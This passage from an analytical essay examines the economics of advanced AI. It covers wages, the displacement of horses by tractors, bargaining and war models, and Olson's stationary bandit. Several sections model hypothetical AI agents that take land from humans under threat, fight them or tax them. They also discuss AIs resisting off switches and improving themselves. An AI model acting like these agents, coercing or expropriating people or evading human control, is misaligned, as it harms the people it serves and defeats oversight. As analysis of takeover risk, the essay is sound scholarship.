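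Wages could fall even if natural resources were plentiful, because workers also compete with automation for capital. In another of Trammell's models, firms can put capital into tools that help people work or into plants that run without people. If the plants improve much faster than the tools, firms move capital into the plants until the remaining workers have almost nothing to work with, and wages fall toward zero.

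### Replies from 2026

Economists who study full automation have become more cautious about its effect on wages. In the latest version of their survey of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending on how output grows as the economy expands, how much natural resources matter, and which technologies improve fastest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a similar result. In its model, workers can keep earning even as the share of tasks that need them approaches zero, if better technology or more capital raises the value of their remaining work fast enough.

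Another reply is that people will pay extra for work because a human does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made this case in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one by an AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, their bids fell sharply for the human-made print but barely changed for the AI-made one. Imas thinks the bidders were paying for a connection with the artist. A doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person might keep a job for the same reason, even if AI did everything else.

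Trammell, who took part in the interview, expects people to spend a shrinking share of their income this way, because machines will keep making new things for them to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400, unable to foresee later inventions, might have predicted that once everyone had enough yogurt and yurts, people would spend the rest of their money on singers.

Patel noted that only humans care whether a human makes the coffee. People will spend some of their money on goods from an automated economy, and the machines will not spend any of it on human baristas. Selling services to each other does not give humans as a group more money for land, just as two barbers who cut each other's hair end the day with no more money than they started with. To outbid AI agents for a field, people would need to sell something the agents want or have income from property.

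Income from property could be enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that wages may collapse while most people become much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that has an interest in this conclusion because it aims to automate all work. Still, the reasoning is the same as for the woman who rents out her plot, and it also depends on whether owners keep the rights to their property.

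### How much would AI have to depend on humans?

Mohseni's model extends the comparison between the woman's work and her plot to all humans and all resources. Humans get a share *x* of the world's resources, and an AI population gets the remaining 1 − *x*. The AI population's output per unit of resources is κ (kappa), so it produces κ(1 − *x*) as long as humans get enough to keep their labor, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less than that, it produces only θκ(1 − *x*), where θ (theta) is its independence. In the basic case, the AI population gives no weight to human welfare.

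Whether exchange can benefit both sides depends partly on what share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything, so *x* was 1, and the model also sets *s* to 1. Humans are therefore as well off as before when *sx* equals 1, which requires a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of them.

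The AI produces θκ with all the resources and no human help, and κ(1 − *x*) with human help. It gains from the exchange only if κ(1 − *x*) is greater than θκ, which means *x* must be less than 1 − θ.

Both sides can gain only if some share is larger than 1/*s* and smaller than 1 − θ. When *s* is 10, independence (θ) must therefore be below 0.9. The minimum share that keeps humans productive must also be smaller than 1 − θ, so if that minimum is more than a tenth of all resources, the limit on independence is below 0.9. This is the first part of Mohseni's Proposition 1.

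Suppose κ is 1,000 and independence is 0.8. The AI would produce 800 alone but 850 if it left humans 15% of the resources, which would make humans better off than before AI. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would produce 950 alone but only 900 if it left humans the 10% they need. A more capable AI has a higher κ, which multiplies all these figures equally and so doesn't change which option produces more. In this part of the model, capability matters only if it makes the AI more independent.

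Comparative advantage guarantees only that humans add something, which means that independence is below 1. If independence is 0.95, human work is still worth buying, since the AI would give up as much as 5% of all resources to keep it. But even if humans received the full 5%, their welfare would be only about 62% of what it was before AI.

Humans may not get a deal that benefits both sides, even when one exists. At an independence of 0.8, any share between 10% and 20% would benefit both. But an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer the smallest share that keeps humans productive, provided humans prefer it to no deal. If that share were 5%, humans would be no better off than at an independence of 0.95.

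The limit of 0.9 depends on the assumption that resources become ten times as productive for everything humans need. This is more plausible for computing than for food, and Mohseni acknowledges that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. But the model also holds total resources fixed. If AI brought new resources into use, humans would need a smaller share of the total, and exchange could benefit both sides at a higher level of independence.

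Humans might also be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails, for instance by sabotaging power plants. Mohseni calls this damage γ (gamma) and measures it as a fraction of the AI's full output. After a failed negotiation, the AI would produce κ(θ − γ) instead of κθ, so it will accept any human share up to 1 − θ + γ, provided the share also keeps humans productive. If the AI is fully independent of humans, they can keep their pre-AI welfare only if γ is greater than 1/*s*. When *s* is 10, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's full output.

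Suppose that humans can destroy 100 units, or 10% of the full output, of the AI with an independence of 0.95. Leaving them a tenth of the resources gives the AI 900 units, which is more than the 850 it would have after a conflict but less than the 950 it would have if humans didn't exist. Mohseni doesn't count this arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI gives up resources to avoid damage. The arrangement also may not last, because the same 100 units would be only 1% of the AI's output once it can produce 10,000.

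## What does the fate of working horses show?

When tractors arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of farm work, but farmers stopped keeping them. Writers on AI use this history to argue that people could lose their livelihoods in the same way.

### What Leontief and Clark inferred

The economist Wassily Leontief was comparing workers to horses by 1966, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes a 1982 article in which he argued that machines had already replaced human muscle and that computers were starting to replace human thought. He concluded that labor would probably not remain the principal factor of production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) compared labor's decline to that of farm horses, which tractors eventually replaced.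 He was forecasting how much production would depend on human work, not whether people would survive. US unemployment was above 10% in 1982 but has mostly stayed far below that since, and most economists now dismiss the comparison.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), the economic historian Gregory Clark concludes more cautiously that nothing guarantees growth will go on favoring unskilled workers. He argues that they gained more from the Industrial Revolution than anyone else. The share of income going to owners of land and capital fell from half or more to less than a quarter. Clark uses horses to show that this outcome was not inevitable, since they too offered only strength, and their value fell below the cost of their feed.

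*Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes a passage on horses from Clark's published book. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. "There was always a wage at which all these horses could have remained employed," Clark writes, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. By Greenspun's summary, Clark thinks millions of the least skilled workers might lose their jobs if growth slowed, the population grew faster or minimum wages rose.

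Clark later imagined cities where whole neighborhoods lived on state support. Kevin Drum responded in Mother Jones (2009) with arithmetic about the Industrial Revolution. If machines cut people's share of the work from 50% to 10%, but output grows from 200 units to 1,000, as many people have jobs as before.

The same arithmetic held for horses until about 1900. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that a horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but the demand for transport grew and horses stayed in work. Railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone looking back from 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new machines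 created work for horses.

### How farms replaced their horses

Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, counts 26.5 million American horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the number on farms peaked slightly later, at 26.7 million in 1918. The date of the low point is less certain. Kilby places it in the 1950s, but the figures were still falling in 1960, and later government surveys missed many horses kept for recreation.

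This table combines Kilby's count with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of farm power.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

The number of tractors reached about a million in 1929 and passed 4.5 million by 1960.

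A grown farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed. Access (2007) reports one British farmer's estimate of five acres, which could have fed six to eight people. In 1915, American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, including 14 million acres for animals in cities and mines. By 1960, they used only 5 million. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which farmers turned over to dairy cows and beef cattle.

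*Learning more from horse employment history* uses a simple example to show why comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep for the day, the farmer does better without the horse.

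The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. A reader asked the essay's author why the value of a horse's work would fall even faster than the price of its feed. The author replied that horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which tractors did not make cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode report that Americans spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses in 1944. The author conceded that the comparison with people is weaker because AI could lower a wider range of living costs than tractors did.

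### Did the horses go to slaughter?

Farmers reduced the number of horses largely by not breeding replacements. Olmstead and Rhode calculate the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio is below 1, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one. They find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%. After adjusting for inflation, horses were worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed breeding males typically fell by more than two thirds over that decade.

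Judging by government figures from about 1930, reduced breeding could account for nearly all of the decline at that time. Keeping the population steady would have taken 1.3 million colts a year, but breeders produced only about half that, a shortfall of 650,000. By Kilby's count, the population fell by an average of 640,000 a year between 1925 and 1930. The average age of the remaining animals also rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

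Slaughter became more important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) compares the number of animals slaughtered each year in federally inspected plants with that year's fall in the number on farms. The plants slaughtered 19,000 in 1940, or 6% of the fall. From 1948 to 1958 the proportion averaged about 40%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. From 1940 to 1958 as a whole, the plants slaughtered about 3.4 million animals while the population fell by 11.4 million.

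That equals 30% of the decline, but a smaller share of all deaths, because births replaced some of the animals that died. The figures leave out other slaughterhouses and begin after almost half of the decline had happened. Olmstead and Rhode add that many farmers who bought a tractor kept their old horses out of attachment.

### Tabarrok's reply

Tabarrok argues that people and AIs are imperfect substitutes, but he thinks horses and engines were nearly perfect substitutes. In *What About The Horses?*, he writes that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at every task, so horses had nothing to specialize in.

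On farms, this wasn't true for decades. Olmstead and Rhode describe early gasoline tractors as huge machines that could plow but not weed between rows of growing crops. The first tractor that could do both, the Farmall, went on sale in 1924. Rubber tires, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. As late as 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Horses specialized in the work that tractors did badly, but this protected them only until engineers improved the tractors. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed a horse.

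Tabarrok's stronger argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new machines. A farmer with a tractor grows much more food than one with a team of horses, so he can earn a good living even when food is cheap.

The history of farm labor supports him. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labor by about 1.7 million workers. Many people could find other work, and Csorba notes that jobs off the farm sped up the merging of small farms. Horses had no other work to move to, because motor vehicles were also replacing them in towns. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

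Farmhands displaced by tractors could retrain for office or factory work because tractors couldn't do those jobs. An AI that could learn any job would compete with people for new work as well as old, so their ability to retrain would protect them much less.

Commenters on Tabarrok's post objected that engines did not have to be perfect substitutes for horses to replace them. Horses could reproduce, find their own food and recover from minor injuries, but these advantages did not save them, because factories could keep building engines for any job in which an engine was even slightly better.

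Tractor manufacturers could increase supply quickly. Olmstead and Rhode count 6 tractor makers in 1905 and 186 in 1921, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his best-selling model from $625 to $395. Cheaper tractors reduced the maximum a farmer would pay for a horse's work, just as cheaper computing would reduce the maximum a clinic would pay the human doctor in Smith's example. AI developers could increase supply even faster by copying programs.

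### Where people differ from horses

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Their owners also decided how many foals they had. Mohseni describes domestication as a relationship that benefits both species but gives one substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care.

Employers don't control human births the way breeders controlled those of horses. This gives people more freedom, but it could also make a fall in wages harder on them. Breeders cut back early, so there were fewer horses left to feed when their work lost its value. If human wages fell below the cost of subsistence within ten years, nearly all the workers affected would be people who are already alive today.

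People, unlike horses, can also vote. Olmstead and Rhode think the land that tractors freed almost surely lowered crop and livestock prices, which added to the pressure for government farm programs. Horses' only advocates were the people who made money from them. One such group, the Horse Association of America, blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying tractors.

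Horses also didn't buy anything, so they could not create work for one another. Tabarrok notes that people spent most of the extra income from mechanized farming on goods and services that horses could not provide, but he expects the owners of AIs to keep paying for human work.

People kept paying for horses as companions and for sport. The American Horse Council, a lobbying group, counted 6.9 million horses in the early 1990s and 9.2 million in 2003, according to Kilby. EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry* gives the council's 2017 count as 7.2 million and reports that only 1.3% of American households own a horse. These horses don't have to work to cover their upkeep, but they need owners who can afford them and enough open land. Kilby asks whether rising land prices and environmental rules will leave riding to the rich.

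Wild horses have no job or owner to lose, but they still depend on what people do with the land. On federal land in the West, a herd can double in five years, and the government removes animals to prevent overgrazing. Until the 1960s, people could kill wild horses so that livestock would have more to eat. A 1971 law protected the herds, and for years, if nobody adopted a captured horse, the government kept it for the rest of its life. In December 2004, a new law let the government sell these horses without restriction, to save the cost of keeping them.

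The most important difference is that horses did not own the land that fed them. When a farmer sold a horse and planted wheat on its three acres, he kept all the income from the wheat. If the horse had owned those acres, it could have lived on the rent after losing its job, though cheaper crops might have lowered the rent. The history of horses is therefore a fair warning for people who live on wages alone, but it provides little evidence about landowners, because farmers never had to choose between renting land from horses and taking it.

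## When is it cheaper to take land than to buy it?

AI agents that want a town's land would face owners who, unlike the horses that farmers replaced, can refuse to sell and may resist. The agents would have to compare the price of the land with the resources they would use up or lose in a fight, which depend partly on how much effort each side puts into fighting.

### Producing or fighting

Economics has traditionally concentrated on exchanges from which both sides gain, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of research on conflict. Much of that research builds on models by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) writes this as E + F = R for each side, where E is the effort it puts into production, F is the effort it puts into fighting and R is its total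 resources. Everything the two sides produce goes into one pool, and their fighting determines each side's share.

A *conflict success function* turns fighting effort into a share of the pool, or into a chance of winning all of it. The most common version is:

p = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Here p is the first side's share or chance, F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m is the *decisiveness* of conflict, or how strongly an advantage in effort affects the outcome. A side that fights twice as hard as the other wins two times in three when m is 1 and about 94% of the time when m is 4. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) applies the idea to strikes, lawsuits, crime and politics as well as war, so "fighting" doesn't have to involve weapons.

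Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that the poorer side in a conflict often gains on the richer side, because the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

Suppose one side has 200 units of resources and the other has 100. Decisiveness is 1, and each unit spent on production adds one unit to the pool. Each side does best by spending 75 units on fighting. The richer side has no reason to spend more than the poorer one, because moving another unit from production to fighting would shrink the pool by one unit whichever side did it. The pool is 150 units, half of what the two sides could have produced without fighting, and each side gets 75. The poorer side started with a third of the resources and ends with half of the income.

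This works less well for a side that is too poor to match its opponent's effort, and it fails if conflict is decisive enough. The next table gives the results when one side has 900 units and the other has 100.

| Decisiveness | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side spends on fighting | Richer side's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 100 | 68% |
| 4 | 192 | 100 | 93% |

The richer side begins with 90% of the resources, so it loses ground when decisiveness is 1 and gains when it is 4.

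The calculation also assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on either side. AI agents that could shut down a town's power grid with an hour of computing would need far less effort than the residents. The paradox of power therefore offers humans little protection against a dominant group, which by definition can overpower them.

### Which prices avoid a fight?

Fighting uses up resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Each can expect an average gain of $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

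The same reasoning gives a range of prices for land. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a group of AI agents and 40 to the woman who owns it. If she can refuse to sell and keep the field, the price will be between 40 and 100.

Now suppose the agents will attack if she refuses to sell. Each side has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs each of them 20. The agents can expect 30 from a fight (half of 100, minus 20), so they will pay up to 70 to avoid one. The owner can expect nothing from a fight (half of 40, minus 20), so she does no worse by selling at any price, even 0. A sale at any price from 0 to 70 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as a fight would.

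If the agents would win 95% of the time at a cost of 2, they can expect 93 from a fight and won't pay more than 7. In general:

highest price = (1 − p) × V + c

The most a taker would pay for land rather than fight for it falls toward zero as the taker becomes more certain of winning and expects to lose less in a fight. There is still a price that both sides prefer to fighting, because the owner expects to get even less from a fight than the taker's highest price. The agents could therefore acquire a whole town's land for almost nothing, without any violence.

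The most the agents will pay drops below 40 once their chance of winning passes 80% if a fight costs them 20, or 62% if it costs them 2. Beyond that point, an owner who was free to refuse would reject every price the agents are willing to pay, so the sale is close to expropriation even if she signs a contract. A sale at 50 made under threat of attack still isn't a trade, even though it would leave her better off than before.

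The threat works only if the agents would gain by carrying it out. If they had an even chance of winning, they would not attack for a field worth 100 when a fight would cost them more than 50, and the price would go back to between 40 and 100. An owner who can make a fight expensive may therefore get a good price even if she would probably lose the fight.

Governments have also bought land when war was possible. Fearon notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana, which the United States bought in 1803.

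### How the United States acquired Indian land

Napoleon could not sell most of Louisiana's land, because Indigenous nations held it. Carlos, Feir and Redish explain in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the United States bought only the exclusive right to negotiate with those nations. It still had to acquire the land from each nation.

Buying land was cheaper at first. The new US government had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. Carlos and colleagues write that Indigenous nations arguably had the stronger forces, partly because bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war on behalf of a few settlers who had intruded on Indian land would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it would be fairer and less expensive to send troops against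 the intruders.

War later became more common. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, use an economic model to explain why, if both sides preferred a settlement. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarizes their counts of treaties and battles. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the army expanded during the Civil War, battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. A Truth on the Market post, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, places the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, at about 1830.

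Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is the standing army, which dates from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, according to Reason, most settlers had to fight for themselves or call on a militia, so they had reason to prefer a peaceful deal. Once there was an army, they could lobby Washington to seize the land for them, and officers needed battles to win promotion. A retelling in The American Conservative adds that the Plains nations followed bison herds, so they had more difficulty enforcing claims to particular land, which made buying it more costly.

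In the price formula, the cost of fighting is only the part that falls on whoever chooses between buying and fighting. If a fight costs 20 but taxpayers pay 18, settlers will offer no more for the land than if the fight cost 2.

The timing fits this explanation, but other things changed as well. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railroads brought settlers onto the Plains. Treaties also ended partly because the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements it had no part in making. In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Indigenous nations, so the number of treaties would have fallen to zero after that whether or not buying land was still cheaper than fighting for it.

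Counting every treaty as a trade also makes the early decades look more peaceful than they were. In 1835, a group of Cherokee who had agreed to move west signed the Treaty of New Echota. The Cherokee Nation objected that the treaty was invalid, and Carlos and colleagues agree that it broke both Cherokee and US law. The army still marched the Cherokee who had stayed in Georgia to Oklahoma.

Carlos and colleagues also trace when Indigenous nations first gave up land in 1,855 present-day counties where this happened between 1790 and 1871. The nations had given up land in half of these counties by the end of the 1820s and in 65% by the end of the 1830s. The share of the total area was smaller because western counties tend to be larger. Still, most of these first transfers happened while treaties far outnumbered battles, so the relative peace did little to slow the loss of land.

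An article from the Independent Institute reports that the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian lands by the twentieth century. That total does not show whether the sellers got a fair price. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a master's thesis that Anderson supervised, uses treaties between Indian tribes and the US government to test a theory of how force affects negotiated settlements. Wood concludes that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

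Carlos and colleagues' evidence on bargaining power supports the same conclusion, though they do not study prices. Even a sparse settler population in a neighboring county made a land transfer more likely, controlling for the number of settlers in the county itself. More settlers meant more demand for land, which should have improved the terms for owners with secure rights. But the political scientist Arthur Spirling, whose study they cite, finds that the wording of land agreements became harsher over the nineteenth century.

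Harsh wording is only indirect evidence of a bad deal, but the price formula shows how sellers could get worse terms even as their land became more valuable. Suppose a field's value to the taker doubles from 100 to 200, while the taker's chance of winning a fight for it rises from 50% to 95%. If fighting still costs the taker 20, the most it will pay for the field falls from 70 to 30.

The law also kept prices down. From 1790, only the federal government could validly buy land from an Indigenous nation, so sellers could not use competing offers to raise the price. This rule was in force throughout the period, so it explains low prices better than it explains worsening terms.

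Other economists object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives. In a model by Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, described in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, settlers choose how much violence to use before they make an offer. The violence includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. Settlers use it to make resistance harder, so that they can pay less for land they then acquire by agreement. Outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the payment. The model does not measure how often this happened, but it identifies a harm that a count of battles leaves out.

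### Why do fights happen if both sides lose by them?

If some price is always better for both sides than fighting, wars need an explanation. Fearon's first explanation is private information. When each of the two people dividing $100 is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight after the costs of fighting, and no split can give them both that much. Talking might correct their mistakes, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating their strength.

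The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is one of Fearon's examples. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about the Russian forces, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own chances, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

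The political scientist Robert Powell doubts that private information can explain long wars, since each side usually learns how strong the other is after a few years of fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he focuses on *commitment problems*, where both sides know the odds but one of them cannot be trusted to keep a deal.

In 1851, more than 100 Indigenous nations in California signed treaties with the United States, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties. One of them, John Weller, argued that the reserved land contained minerals and that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging there became profitable. The Senate rejected the treaties, and according to Carlos and colleagues, the nations lost their land without compensation.

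Committing to a deal is hardest when power is shifting quickly. Suppose a town and a group of AI agents share resources that yield 100 a year for two years. The town has an 80% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 10% chance next year. Each side loses 20 if they fight, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

The town can expect 140 from fighting now (80% of 200, minus 20). If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year the agents could expect 70 from a fight (90% of 100, minus 20), so they will leave the town at most 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130, so the town attacks.

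Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the town all 100 this year and 45 next year. The town would get 145 instead of 140, and the agents would get 55 instead of the 20 they can expect from a fight now. But next year the agents could expect 70 by fighting, so they would break the deal.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what the agents can expect from a fight rises by 50, from 20 to 70, while avoiding a fight saves the two sides only 40. Fearon adds that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

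Disputes over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems. Powell notes that two states could draw lots for a piece of territory, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand it over. He identifies the cost of defense as a separate cause of war, since a state may prefer to fight if keeping up defenses forever would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat.

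### Are humans and AIs especially likely to fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that private information and commitment problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs. He considers AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's, and leaves out vastly stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. Under the price formula, that is also the reason to worry about those stronger AIs, since they would have little reason to pay for land.

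One participant in the forum discussion *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* finds it reasonable to think that AIs would compromise, because many social scientists think war is usually costly. Goldstein accepts that war is costly but thinks humans and AIs would struggle to reach a deal and keep it.

It is hard to estimate who would win a war between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident because they will keep thinking of AIs as docile tools.

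Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal. A deal fails only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, which can happen even if only one side is overconfident. The more a fight would cost, the further above 100% the total must be. Suppose the field is worth 100 to the agents and 40 to its owner. If a fight costs each side 20, a price of 20 suits both even if each is certain of winning. If a fight costs each side only 5 and each puts its own chance of winning at 80%, the agents will pay at most 25 and the owner will want at least 27. Overconfidence is most likely to prevent a deal when both sides expect a fight to cost little.

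Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may speed up their own development. METR found rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can finish, which is consistent with this argument. But Goldstein's evidence for sudden jumps comes from benchmarks, which he says are a poor guide to who would win a war. Whether shifts in power are sudden matters because he cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often reach a bargain when the shift is gradual.

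Some deals would shift power between the two sides. Humans could demand more later if AIs accepted an off switch, as could AIs if humans let them improve themselves. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

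Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities or civilians. This affects how destructive a war would be more than whether it would start. But AIs would have data centers and power plants to lose, and Goldstein suggests matching each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

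In the two-year example, the town has a reason to attack first because its position is getting worse. But humans are in a better position than most declining powers, because they build the AIs and could slow the shift in power. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. If slower development gave the agents a 70% chance of winning next year instead of 90%, they could expect only 50 from a fight and could credibly leave the town up to 50. Waiting could then be worth as much as 150 to the town, compared with 140 from attacking now, so the town would have a reason to keep the peace. The agents would still get at least half of next year's yield.

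## Would an unstoppable AI take everything or leave people enough to keep producing?

Slowing AI development helps only while people could still resist. A town could not bargain with an unstoppable AI by threatening to fight it. But if the AI took everything the town had this year, the residents would have little reason to mine zinc next year, and the AI would lose that zinc even without any resistance. Some economists think this loss would be enough to keep the AI from taking everything.

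### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, begins by asking why most subjects of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China, apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits would soon have moved on. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated the large roving band led by White Wolf.

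Olson argues that when many roving bandits compete, people produce little because anything they make will soon be stolen. A *stationary bandit* keeps one territory to himself and takes only part of what his subjects make, so that they go on producing.

Suppose a town digs 100 tons of zinc a year if its ruler takes 30% of it, 40 tons if he takes 60%, and 5 tons if he takes everything. He gets 30 tons a year at the lowest rate, 24 at the middle one and 5 at the highest, so a ruler who cares only about his own income chooses 30%.

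He also has a reason to spend money on the town. At a tax rate of 30%, he receives 30 cents of each extra dollar the town earns, so he will pay for peace, roads or power lines as long as each dollar he spends raises the town's income by at least $3.33. He would not spend $1 million on a power line that raised the town's income by $2 million, even though the town would gain. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

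In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove that a ruling majority that also earns income in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat does, because a fall in output reduces its earnings as well as its tax revenue. If the majority's share of market income is large enough, it takes nothing for itself. By the same reasoning, an AI that owned most of the town's businesses would tax the rest lightly, but only because it already had most of the income.

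Real dictators may not behave this way. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power rather than revenue. A stationary bandit also has more to lose than a roving one, so he may resist reforms that would make his subjects rich and free enough to overthrow him. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) sets this problem aside by assuming that the ruler keeps power forever without spending anything to keep it.

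An AI that no human could threaten would fit that assumption better than Stalin did. But it might still worry that a prosperous town would build a rival AI. That worry would give it a reason to restrict people's access to computers, even if doing so lowered its revenue.

### Punishing the AI or moving away

Thompson applies Olson's theory to AI in four cases, in which humans become progressively weaker. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) describes the paper as a welcome contribution from economics to the debate about AI doom, but not one that settles it.

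In the first case, humans can still punish theft, so the AI buys zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it. The threat is credible only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Suppose the AI steals zinc worth 10. The town will recover the zinc and cut the AI's power if doing so costs 6, but not if it costs 15. At 15, the AI expects to go unpunished, so it steals. Thompson compares this to the crimes that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

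An AI could steal many small amounts, none of them worth punishing. The town might then do better to punish every theft, even at a loss, to discourage later ones. Thompson's first case leaves out this possibility because it covers only one theft.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area, and the local AI gets less from then on. It may therefore do better to *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by stealing less.

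Moving away works better for a miner than for the owner of the mine, who can't take the ore with her. Moving also helps only if the rival is less greedy than the local AI, perhaps because it has little use for zinc. Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might collude, which would leave people with nowhere to go. Rivalry between AIs could also harm humans in ways that this model leaves out.

### When does taxing pay better than seizing?

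In Thompson's third case, humans can neither punish the AI nor leave. The AI can trade with them, tax them or seize everything. Thompson assumes that trade earns the AI the least, so it chooses between taxing and seizing.

The AI's choice depends on how patient it is. The *discount factor*, written δ (delta), measures this patience as the value today of receiving one unit of a good a year from now. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 tons of zinc next year as much as 90 tons now.

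Let S be what the AI gets from seizing everything once, T the yearly tax, and s what it can seize in each later year, after people have lost their reason to produce. Taxing forever is worth:

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

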